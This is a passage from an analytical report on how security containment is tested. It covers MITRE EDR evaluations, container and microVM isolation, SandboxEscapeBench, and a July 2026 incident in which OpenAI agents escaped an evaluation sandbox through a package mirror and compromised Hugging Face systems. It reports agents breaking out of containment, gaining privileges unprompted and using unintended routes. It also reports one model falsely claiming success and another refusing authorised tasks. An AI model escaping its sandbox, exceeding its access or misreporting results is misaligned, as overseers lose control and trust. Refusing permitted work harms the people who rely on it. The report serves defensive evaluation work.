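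To arrive at a percentage, somebody has to decide what to count. A footnote to the Sophos claim says that the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. IT-Administrator recounted the public data under a stricter rule, accepting only Tactic and Technique alerts that appeared without a prior configuration change. The results depend heavily on the rule:

| What counts as a detection | Product | Sub-steps detected, out of 90 |
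|---|---|---|
| Any alert, configuration-change run | Sophos | 90 |
| Technique alert, configuration-change run | Sophos | 86 |
| Tactic or Technique alert, no configuration change | Best three of 11 | 89 or 90 |
| Tactic or Technique alert, no configuration change | Median of 11 | 33 |
| Tactic or Technique alert, no configuration change | Weakest of 11 | 10 |

Some products did come close to perfection without a single false alarm, but the median product detected only 37% of the sub-steps under the strict rule. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) puts the average for the same round at almost 100%, without explaining how it was calculated, and concludes that the test has become too easy. Whatever the method, a test isn't too easy if the median product finds only about a third of the sub-steps unaided.

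A vendor can also count whole steps. If its product detected one sub-step in each of the 16 steps, the vendor could claim that it detected all 16, even though it missed 74 of the 90 sub-steps. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) report a similar case from the 2020 round in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. CrowdStrike claimed full coverage of all 20 steps, but its product missed 22 of the 174 sub-steps and raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it recorded.

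In 2023, according to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks considered itself the only vendor with a perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. The CrowdStrike and Microsoft figures included activity that their products had only logged. All three claims could be accurate because the scores measured different things.

Overall percentages can also hide large differences between scenarios. In the 2025 round, one product identified the tactic or technique for 23 of the 28 Mustang Panda sub-steps, but for none of the 62 in the Scattered Spider scenario, which took place largely in cloud and login systems. A company that keeps its data in the cloud would learn almost nothing from that product's overall percentage.

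Knowing which techniques a product has detected before doesn't help much either. Shen and colleagues found that every product recorded the technique "Archive Collected Data" in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 recorded it in 2022, when MITRE carried out the technique differently under the same label. An enforcement layer that is said to cover data exfiltration might do equally badly against a transfer its developers had not thought of.

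### Recording an attack and stopping it

The protection tests are closer to what an enforcement layer has to do, and products did less evenly on them. Shen and colleagues analysed nine such tests from the 2022 round, which imitated attacks by the groups Wizard Spider and Sandworm. Of the round's 30 participants, 22 entered the protection tests. In each of the first two tests, 21 products blocked the attack, but only 12 did in a test where the attacker just copied system data. On the one Linux test, nine of the 17 products that supported Linux blocked an attack much like those that most products had stopped on Windows.

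In the first test, 19 products had blocked the attack by the point where Shen and colleagues considered its intent obvious. The other three had recorded the connected chain of events, which was enough to act on, but they reacted later or not at all.

Shen and colleagues think products need to detect several linked steps before their confidence is high enough to block. Their main evidence is a group of four protection tests that had formed one continuous attack in the detection test. When these were run separately, three of the four had clearly lower block rates than the first two tests. However, Shen and colleagues note that the steps in these tests were also stealthier, so the lack of context may not fully explain the lower rates.

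Actions that resemble ordinary work were the hardest to judge. When an attacker collected email, products recorded it about 95% of the time but raised an alarm in only 37.5% of the recorded cases. Programs with no harmless use in an office were much easier to judge. Supervising agents in the same way would be difficult, because an agent that exceeds its task will mostly be running ordinary commands with valid access rights. Kairos, described earlier, holds doubtful actions until their consequences are visible, whereas an EDR product usually has to decide while the program is running.

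### Counting alerts and false alarms

Through the 2023 round, MITRE measured only what products detected, so a vendor could set its product to raise an alarm at almost anything without a penalty in the evaluation. Shen and colleagues listed the volume of false alarms, response times and the raw logs among the most important missing data.

MITRE (2024) announced that its new round would look at efficiency, including true and false positives, and MITRE Engenuity (2024) added background noise to the scenarios. The evaluations' general manager told CyberScoop, in an interview that MITRE republished, that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates in that round. IT-Administrator reports that Forrester counted more than a million alerts from one product across three scenarios. Techzine says that some vendors set their products to raise alerts on all kinds of background noise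 to score well, which would overwhelm a real security team.

In 2025, products with similar detection results again differed widely in how many alerts they produced. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections per scenario, mostly because their products combine related alerts into one case. Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, though some were of low or medium severity and an analyst might never see them. In the protection test that contained only harmless activity, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked some of it. CrowdStrike and Sophos had both advertised 100% detection, but their products would have created very different workloads for an administrator.

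IT-Administrator's recount found 40 false alarms in total. Three products raised none, and one product in the top third for detection raised 12. Two products with below-average detection raised nine each, so more false alarms did not reliably mean better detection.

These counts don't give a false alarm rate. MITRE plants a limited number of harmless actions that products should ignore, and an employee of the vendor Bitdefender has pointed out that they cover only a fraction of the possible mistakes. Even a product that did well in the evaluation may produce mostly false alarms on a real network, for the base-rate reason Axelsson gave. The planted actions are still useful because they penalize a product that blocks everything. A test of agent containment could include permitted transfers for the same reason.

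### Why vendors left

The number of participants fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Eleven of the 19 vendors on MITRE's published list for 2024 did not take part in 2025, and three vendors not on that list joined.

The best-known vendors to withdraw were Microsoft, in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, both on 12 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that they gave almost identical reasons. Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne wanted to put its engineers on customer projects and its product plans, and Palo Alto Networks wanted to speed up work on its platform.

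Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE, which tries to make each round harder than the last, may have gone too far in 2025. Vendors used to help set the test's objectives at a yearly forum, which had lapsed over the previous couple of years, and Clancy promised to revive it. A product manager at ManageEngine, which was planning to enter in 2026, cited the new alert counts and the untested cloud scenarios as further difficulties.

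Others in the industry were blunter. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said companies were spending heavily on publicity instead of security. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck made a similar complaint.

The stated reasons for withdrawing are plausible, but a vendor with strong past results also has more to lose than to gain by taking part again. Palo Alto Networks says its product identified the technique in 100% of cases in the previous two evaluations, without delays or configuration changes. A vendor with that record can at best repeat it, and competitors will advertise anything worse. If it stays away, it can keep citing the old result. Microsoft was still using its 2024 results in its marketing six months before it withdrew. These incentives don't prove that either company left to avoid a bad result.

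MITRE responded calmly in public. Trifiletti attributes the changes in participation to the programme's natural tempo and to how vendors balance their products and market needs. In February 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council to help sustain ATT&CK and the evaluations long term.

Voluntary entry creates a selection problem. Vendors who expect to do badly can stay away, so the participants' average is a poor measure of the products on the market, and a change in the average from one year to the next may only reflect who entered. Voluntary entry also limits how difficult a test can become. MITRE, which doesn't sell security products and had good reason to make its test demanding, lost participants when it did. A benchmark for agent containment that relied on volunteers would probably face the same pressure sooner, because there are fewer vendors to lose.

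### The 2026 round and a competitor

MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026*, its programme of March events, announced that the 2026 round would have a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results". If that means vendors can no longer retune their products during the test and advertise the outcome, it would remove one of the main sources of perfect scores. The unified framework would also leave vendors less room to invent their own scoring, although MITRE would then have to defend its choice of what to count.

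At least one company, Field Effect (2026), confirmed in May that it would take part, without any adjustments for the scenario. MITRE released the 2025 results on 10 December of that year, and no 2026 results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are taking part in PIVOT, a new test by SE Labs, a commercial laboratory in London. The test imitates known attack groups and runs from July to October 2026, with results due in January 2027. It follows complete attack chains, whereas MITRE's protection tests cover separate stages of an attack. SE Labs intends to distinguish between products that only noticed an attack, those that raised an alert while the attacker carried on, and those that interrupted the attack before serious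 harm. This distinction is also useful for enforcement layers, because a quick alert may be worthless if the data has already gone.

Palo Alto Networks left the MITRE evaluations to save resources, but was taking part in PIVOT a year later. Perhaps PIVOT takes less effort, or the company prefers PIVOT's terms. SE Labs ran the pilot privately and collected feedback from participating vendors. In the full test, vendors learn of their weaknesses before publication, and analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester check the evidence. Their checks should make outright errors less likely, but don't affect which vendors choose to enter.

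### Certificates, payment and the NSS Labs dispute

Some laboratories publish only the successes. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) describes a test of 14 business products against 50 multi-stage attacks. Eleven reached the 92% threshold for certification, and AV-Comparatives did not name the three that fell short. In a separate 2026 detection test, it listed nine certified products and again kept the others confidential. A buyer who can't find a product on the list doesn't know whether it failed or never entered. Withholding the names of products that fail makes it easier to attract participants, since a vendor risks little by trying.

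Payment can have the same effect. Commercial laboratories often charge the vendors they test, for example for entry or for a licence to advertise a result, and an unhappy vendor can switch to another laboratory. Shen and colleagues criticise commercial evaluations for opaque methods that could be biased for commercial reasons. They offer no proof of bias, and laboratories also have reputations to protect, but a buyer should still ask who paid for a test and whether the vendor could have blocked publication of the result.

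A laboratory can avoid depending on vendors by obtaining their products itself and testing them with or without consent. NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, tried this, and in February 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's endpoint product. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had obtained access improperly and that the test was flawed. The judge refused to block publication. In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include vendors and testers. NSS accused them of conspiring to prevent independent tests, partly through licence terms that forbade testing without permission.

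NSS and CrowdStrike settled in 2019. NSS withdrew its 2017 results for CrowdStrike and acknowledged that the test was incomplete and that the product's blocking features had not been properly enabled. NSS closed the following year. The vendors' complaint had some merit, because an outsider can easily misconfigure a complicated product and then report the mistake as a weakness in the product. But requiring the vendor's permission for every test would let vendors decide which tests buyers see.

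AMTSO's testing standard, adopted in 2018, is meant to manage this conflict through procedure. Testers tell vendors about a public test in advance, disclose their plan and give vendors a chance to comment, and AMTSO checks whether the tester followed the rules. The standard covers how testers and vendors deal with each other and doesn't prescribe which attacks to use, so a test can comply with it and still be easy. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists the official test number of one recent test and the vendors covered. Microsoft is among them, so it is still covered by some public testing despite its withdrawal from MITRE.

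### AMTSO's framework for malware-analysis sandboxes

AMTSO's Sandbox Evaluation Framework covers malware-analysis sandboxes, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing agent sandboxes. A malware-analysis sandbox runs a suspicious file in a controlled environment to find out what the file does, and its main product is a report on the file. An agent sandbox limits what a useful program can reach, which it can do without producing a report.

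AMTSO (2025) sets out six criteria for malware-analysis sandboxes: analysis capability, resistance to evasion, scalability, reporting, automation and security compliance. Testers combine the scores using weights that depend on whether the sandbox will be used to process large volumes of malware, sort phishing reports, find previously unknown attacks or gather intelligence on attackers.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one product scores 9 out of 10 for analysis and 4 for scalability, while another scores 6 and 9. The first product wins 7.5 to 6.9 if analysis gets 70% of the weight, but loses 5.5 to 8.1 if scalability does. Both rankings are valid because buyers have different needs, and publishing the weights is more honest than hiding them in a single score.

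Averaging would be risky for agent containment because a product with excellent reporting could make up for a poor score on preventing escape and still be unsafe. A tester could set a minimum score for containment and apply the weights only to products that meet it. It would also matter who sets the weights. The working group behind AMTSO's framework included OPSWAT and VMRay, which know the subject well but have an interest in which qualities count because they sell malware-analysis sandboxes.

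### A test by academics

Karantzas and Patsakis, at the University of Piraeus and the Athena Research Center, ran a small test that did not follow MITRE's script. They used a Gartner market report to select eleven leading EDR products and prepared four attacks of the kind that might follow a deceptive email. They adapted widely available tools and tried to keep any alerts low in severity so that a busy analyst would overlook them. For each attack, they examined whether the product blocked it, what the product logged and what severity it assigned to the event.

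Karantzas and Patsakis conclude that the products failed to prevent and log most of the attacks, but in MITRE's 2022 round, three quarters of the products recorded more than 80% of the attack steps. These results are compatible because MITRE imitated groups whose habits were public and gave vendors months to prepare, whereas Karantzas and Patsakis tried to avoid detection. The DARPA evaluations had showed a similar gap between familiar attacks and new ones.

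Four attacks are too few to measure that gap, and Karantzas and Patsakis warn readers not to choose a product based on their results. They tested EDR alone, without the firewalls and other defences a company would normally have, and they note that an experienced team could improve a product considerably by customising its rules. But two researchers needed only four attacks to find serious weaknesses in products that dominated the market, while vendors were advertising full coverage in MITRE's evaluations.

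## Container isolation: exploit collections, bounties and SandboxEscapeBench

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel. It limits what those processes can see and use, whereas an endpoint monitor has to judge whether an action looks hostile. A tester can therefore ask the simpler question of whether anything got out. Researchers have tried to answer it by replaying old exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), measuring how much kernel code a contained program uses, and paying hackers to break out. In 2026 researchers added a benchmark in which AI agents attempt the escape.

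### One kernel or two

When a coding agent installs a library in a container, its package manager makes system calls to the host's kernel to open files and connections. The kernel allows or refuses each call based on which files and network interfaces the container may see, which administrator privileges it holds and which system calls it may make. As with Codex's kernel-based sandbox, a flaw anywhere in that kernel can undo all of these checks at once, along with the separation from every other container on the host.

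In a microVM, the same request goes to the virtual machine's own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls the virtual machine but needs another flaw to reach the host. *Firecracker* (2020), which describes Amazon's microVM software, says that this moves the critical interface to "a boundary supported in hardware and comparatively simpler software". Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaces, has more than 1.4 million. The microVM makes the host's kernel harder to reach, but that kernel stays in the trusted computing base because Firecracker relies on KVM, a hypervisor inside the Linux kernel.

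Williams, Koller and Lum (2018) accept in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* that a narrow interface to the host improves isolation, but argue that this doesn't require a virtual machine. They propose moving parts of the kernel, such as the network software, into ordinary programs. Google's gVisor is a similar design, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself.

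*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC warns that the separation a standard container gets from the kernel is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. It recommends a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and privileges that the workload doesn't need.

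Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst as saying that containers are no longer a security boundary, partly because 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities had been published since the start of 2026. That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the rise mainly to people searching the code with AI tools, and many of the finds are low-priority flaws in obscure drivers. Judging a container requires knowing how many flaws a process inside it can exploit.

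### Replaying known exploits

Lin, Lei and colleagues tested this directly in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018). In October 2017 they took the latest 100 Linux exploits from each of the four categories in Exploit-DB, a public collection, and kept the 223 that might work against a container. They then dropped most near-duplicates and the exploits that failed on ordinary Linux, which left 88. They ran each one by hand on ordinary Linux and again with a container under the default settings of Docker, the most familiar container software.

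Fifty of the 88 exploits (57%) still worked. That sounds damning, but most of the successes have little to do with escape:

| What the exploit attacks | Worked on ordinary Linux | Still worked with a default container |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 29 | 25 |
| Server programs | 14 | 11 |
| Software libraries | 8 | 8 |
| The kernel | 37 | 6 |

For web applications, servers and libraries, Lin and colleagues put the vulnerable program inside the container and attacked it from outside. The 44 successful attacks show that a container doesn't protect a program from its own flaws. Only the 37 kernel exploits started inside the container, as an agent would, and six of them (16%) worked. Four gained full administrator rights and two disrupted the system.

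How well Docker contained the same set of exploits depended heavily on its configuration. Of the 88 exploits that Lin and colleagues ran, 37 were meant to gain administrator rights, seven of them by attacking ordinary programs instead of the kernel. Only four of the 37 worked under the default settings, all of them kernel exploits. When the container also had permission to administer the network, which some legitimate programs need, 11 worked. Four of the additional seven use the same flaw, so the size of the increase partly reflects which exploits people happened to publish. A loose setting for one protection can also cancel a strict setting for another.

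The study provides less evidence on hardened containers. Limits on processor time and memory stopped five more exploits, all of them attempts to crash or overload something. Lin and colleagues also wrote a kernel change that stopped all 11 exploits for gaining administrator rights. But they designed it by studying those same 11, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against exploits they hadn't seen.

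Replaying known exploits is a good way to test whether a configuration blocks an attack when the flaw is present. This is useful because nobody can patch an undiscovered flaw, and the next one may resemble the old ones. The tests are also easy to repeat whenever the settings change. But they can't show how many unknown flaws the kernel contains, and a container that blocks every exploit in the collection has been tested only against publicly known attacks.

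### Measuring how much kernel code a workload uses

One could try to gauge the risk from unknown flaws by measuring how much code might contain them. *Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018) describes an early attempt by James Bottomley, an IBM engineer, to replace the many claims about containers and virtual machines with a measurement. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) made a more detailed measurement in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*. They ran four small workloads (processor, network, memory and files) for ten minutes each and recorded every line of the host's kernel that executed. They also counted the system calls that each platform could make to the host.

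| Platform | System calls allowed, of about 350 | Host kernel lines executed, of 806,318 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | no special limit | 63,163 (7.8%) |
| Firecracker microVM | 36 | 77,392 (9.6%) |
| Linux container | all except 44 | 90,595 (11.2%) |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 (11.3%) |

gVisor looks far more restrictive than a container when measured by system calls, but no better when measured by lines of kernel code. Anjali and colleagues found that gVisor handles most requests itself but still depends on much the same kernel functions as a container, though it often calls them less frequently.

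Ranking platforms by line count alone would also make an ordinary process with no isolation the safest option, because isolation adds code, such as virtual networking and extra checks, that counts against the platform. The count therefore can't measure security by itself. It covers only the code that harmless programs used in ten minutes, whereas an attacker would look for code that such programs rarely touch. It also doesn't account for who controls the requests. With gVisor, an attacker would normally have to subvert gVisor's own kernel before choosing what to send to the host. Anjali and colleagues say their measurements give only a hint about security, and that a narrower interface helps only if it cuts off code likely to contain vulnerabilities. They tested versions from around January 2020, so the exact figures have probably changed.

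Even a small share of reachable code can contain many exploitable flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run in October 2026 in which AI agents searched the latest Linux kernel for flaws. The agents first selected the security-relevant code that a user with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the total. They found 948 distinct flaws in that code and wrote a working exploit for each that gives an ordinary user full administrator rights.

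The agents attacked a standard desktop system rather than a container, whose default settings would presumably block many of the exploits. In the study by Lin and colleagues, four of the 30 kernel exploits of this type worked from inside a default container. The same proportion of 948 would be about 126. This is a very rough estimate, because both the flaws and the default settings have changed since 2017. But an attacker needs only one way out, and about a dozen would remain even if the true proportion were ten times lower.

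Prompt patching would not have fixed all the flaws either. Before the run, a host with every available update had all 948. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 of them in the main source code.

### What a bounty can prove

A bounty programme pays outsiders to break a system under published rules. Google has run one against its container service since 2020. Participants connect to a live target and try to read a secret text, called a flag, that they can reach only by breaking out of the container. As of 2022, every captured flag had been reached through a kernel flaw, according to Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit*. This fits the view that the shared kernel is the weak point of a carefully configured container, although Google was also paying people to look for kernel flaws.

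After 42 submissions, Google (2023) moved kernel exploits to a separate programme, kernelCTF, with a maximum payout of $133,337. Under Google's rules from when Linux 6.1 was the current long-term version, participants captured a flag to prove that their exploit worked on a system they didn't control. Exploits that succeeded in at least 90% of runs earned a bonus, and participants had to publish their exploits for others to study. A kernelCTF payout is therefore better evidence than most vendors offer, and better than a published vulnerability, which may be impossible to exploit in practice.

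The number of payouts is much less informative. Under those rules, Google paid only for the first successful exploit of each long-term kernel release and moved to a new release every two to four weeks. That target could therefore produce at most about 26 payouts a year, however many flaws the kernel had. Other contests have similar limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes how Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the security firm STAR Labs, prepared a kernel exploit for a 2026 contest and drew eighth place in the running order. The organisers closed the category after three winners, so the exploit never appeared in the results.

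In 2026, the cloud company Vercel paid $50,000 for an escape from a virtual machine to its host, and Google paid $250,000 for a different one, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. One engineer claimed that the flaw Vercel bought could have sold for $1 million to criminals. These prices mostly reflect what each buyer had decided to pay, so they are a poor measure of how hard the systems are to break.

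AI has further weakened the link between price and difficulty. OpenAI's run cost $1,279 in computing credits per exploit. Contests had paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for exploits of the same kind, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. The comparison somewhat understates the AI's cost because the credits don't cover the researchers' time, but staff costs can't easily explain so wide a gap. A bounty that went unclaimed in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could afford to find now.

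The two escapes from virtual machines also test the claim that a microVM is the stronger boundary. The flaw that Google paid for had gone unnoticed in KVM for 16 years, in code that most standard deployments don't use, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the flaw found in Vercel's challenge in the host kernel's networking code, which handles traffic from virtual machines, rather than in KVM or Firecracker. The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, later demonstrated a full escape from Firecracker, but ran Firecracker without the companion program that operators are supposed to use to strip its privileges. Amazon said that its own services were unaffected.

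MicroVMs do fail, partly because they still depend on the host's kernel. Two publicised escapes, compared with hundreds of new kernel flaws, are some evidence that they fail less often. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had searched both boundaries equally hard. OpenAI's count covers ways for an ordinary user to become an administrator, not ways out of a virtual machine.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

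Exploit collections and bounties were designed with human attackers in mind. SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI agents instead. Marchand and colleagues put an agent in a container, tell it to escape and check whether it can read a file outside the container.

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the designers planted:

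- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers across machines.
- Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their privileges. Some of these involve a flaw in the runtime and others an operator who granted too much.
- Six concern the kernel and how the container is separated from it.

To make the test safe, Marchand and colleagues run each container inside a virtual machine and place the flag in the virtual machine's files. An agent that escapes the container gets the flag but is still inside the virtual machine. The agent passes if it submits the exact text of the flag and fails otherwise, which avoids the arguments over partial credit that surround the MITRE results. Falsely announcing success, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 87% of its failed runs, doesn't earn a pass.

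The agent has a command line and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness is present. Each model attempts each task five times, for 90 attempts in total. In the original tests, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

Marchand and colleagues also gave models a working solution for every task and confirmed that the models could reach the flag. This is a positive control, a violation planted to show that a test can detect one. Without it, the researchers could not rule out that an unsolved task was broken.

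A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1, an obvious misconfiguration that a specialist would exploit within ten minutes, to 5, which could take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently. One gave the same rating as the first expert on 11 of the 18 tasks and the other on 10, and their ratings rarely differed from the first expert's by more than one level.

### From half the attempts to every task

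In the first round, GPT-5 had a success rate of 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.49. Both reached 0.40 on level 3 tasks, and no model solved anything at level 4 or 5. With six tasks at the two easiest levels and seven at level 3, these figures imply that Opus 4.5 succeeded in practically every attempt at the six easiest tasks. Its overall rate is therefore a misleading summary, because it nearly always got out of a badly configured container and never got past the hardest weaknesses. With a different mix of tasks, the same model could have scored anywhere from 0 to about 1.

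Five attempts are also too few to show that a model can't do something. A model that fails a task five times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one token budget doesn't rule out a weakness, because success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to keep trying.

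Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. They compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, which is probably the share of tasks it solved at least once, since ten of 18 is 56%. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some of the improvement presumably came from the token budget, which was 40 times larger.

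The benchmark's public version is now saturated, so it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Its results still support assuming that a capable agent will find and use any known weakness of these kinds, and operators should plan on that basis. An agent may do so without being told to escape. SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents adapted a public exploit for a known kernel flaw and used it to gain higher privileges inside one of the company's own environments.

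Saturation also provides no evidence about *unknown* weaknesses, because the benchmark contains none. AISI notes in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* that every successful breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability. OpenAI's October run went well beyond that, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview independently developed exploits to gain administrator rights on Linux. AISI keeps a private set of tasks, which may remain useful for longer.

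### Unintended solutions and crashes

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended solutions. Two agents ignored the container's planted weakness and logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with publicly known default credentials. In two other cases, an agent exploited a different flaw in the same outdated kernel because it was easier to use than the planted one. The designers closed these routes and now check the records of successful escapes to see which path the agent took.

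A captured flag proves that an agent escaped, but doesn't show which flaw it used. OpenAI also had this problem in an early run, when agents claimed 200 working exploits and human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned.

If a test is meant to measure skill at a particular kind of attack, an unintended solution is an error, much like the accidental clues in the DARPA data. But for someone who wants to know whether a container holds, it is a valid escape and probably the most useful result. The default credentials are a good example, because the mistake was in the testers' own virtual machine, not in the container under test.

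The longer runs brought another complication. Agents sometimes crashed their own environment in the middle of an exploit and could not continue. Marchand and colleagues count these attempts as failures:

| Model | Failed attempts, of 90 | Failures in which the environment crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

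Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts (84%), and all 14 failures involved a crash. Excluding crashed attempts raises its score to 100% and that of Opus 4.6 from 66% to 84%. Marchand and colleagues defend counting crashes as failures by arguing that a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable when measuring an agent's ability to escape undisturbed.

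An operator might count some crashes as containment failures. Across all the newer models, 18 of the 75 crashes made the whole virtual machine unresponsive, not just the container. On a shared server, such a crash would also stop everyone else's containers. The agent has not read any secrets, but it has done damage outside its container, which the container was supposed to prevent. A test of products should probably report crashes separately instead of counting them as successes for either the agent or the container.

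### Why the score ranks models and not products

SandboxEscapeBench tests different models against the same containers. A test that compares products would have to run the same agent against each one, with the same instructions and token budget.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5, though the containers were no stronger. It often asked for proof of authorisation or declared the task impossible, and in 92% of its failed attempts it stopped before using up its tokens. A vendor who tested a sandbox with GPT-5.2 would therefore see fewer escapes than one who tested the same sandbox with GPT-5.

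Planted weaknesses also make it hard to test a product that never grants the excessive privilege a task depends on. If the tester adds the privilege, the test no longer applies to the product as sold. If the tester leaves it out, the task has no known solution and the product passes automatically. Either way, the tester learns little that they could not have learned from the product's settings.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what a buyer might pay for. Nobody monitors the agent, it has no need to be stealthy, and escapes from the hypervisor are out of scope. The virtual machine keeps the experiment safe, and Marchand and colleagues assume that it is secure. The benchmark cannot score an enforcement layer in a hypervisor or a network gateway. Marchand and colleagues state that their results do not estimate how likely a defended system is to be compromised.

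Vendors cite the scores anyway. In LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, Alex Zenla, the founder of Edera, which sells hypervisor-based isolation, cites the success rates of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as proof that agents can find the bugs they need to break out of a container. The benchmark shows only that they can find planted bugs. OpenAI's run supports Zenla's claim much better. Edera's product wasn't tested in either the benchmark or OpenAI's run, so neither is evidence about it.

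Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. This seems right, but their scores don't fully support it, because every container they tested had a planted weakness. The recommendation also depends on how often real containers have such weaknesses, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The new kernel flaws and the NCSC's advice support the recommendation more strongly.

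Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a separate test from SandboxEscapeBench, comes closer to what a buyer needs. It has 15 challenges and lets users substitute their own container for the supplied one. One challenge uses a default container with no planted weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it. To pass an escape challenge, an agent must write a file on the host, which is a stricter standard than reading one.

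According to the documentation, "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent never made a successful attempt. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each escaped in the same five of seven challenges, even though GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini. All three failed one of the other two because the container lacked files needed for the planted weakness to work. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed to find secrets in a cloud service, but the test environment didn't contain that service. These failures came from faults in the test, so a buyer can't treat them as evidence that a container is secure.

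## The OpenAI evaluation environment that failed in July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from an environment that the company had built to contain them, through a service that its own network rules allowed. Unlike the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, this one had not been planted. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the times of many events to the minute and covers what staff noticed beforehand and what they did about it. The report is probably the most detailed public account of a containment system failing in use.

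Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which made the mistakes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but their review did not cover the company's own investigation or planned repairs, so the record of warnings and repairs depends mainly on OpenAI's own account.

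### The intended design

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out attacks, so that it could measure the most the models could do. The environment therefore had to confine agents that had been assigned to attack software.

Each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately, so an agent that took over its container would not automatically gain a network connection. To keep containers from contacting public registries, the company ran an internal package mirror, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched software from the internet and passed it to the containers. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network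 access only for installing packages through this mirror.

The agents reached the internet through the trusted mirror and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The arrangement is sensible on paper, and many companies use something like it.

### Why testing the sandbox was not enough

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws in the package service. Testing could have missed these flaws. On 9 July, an agent gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package mirror. A tester who tried a forbidden connection from inside would have been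 blocked in the same way and could easily have concluded that the environment was sealed.

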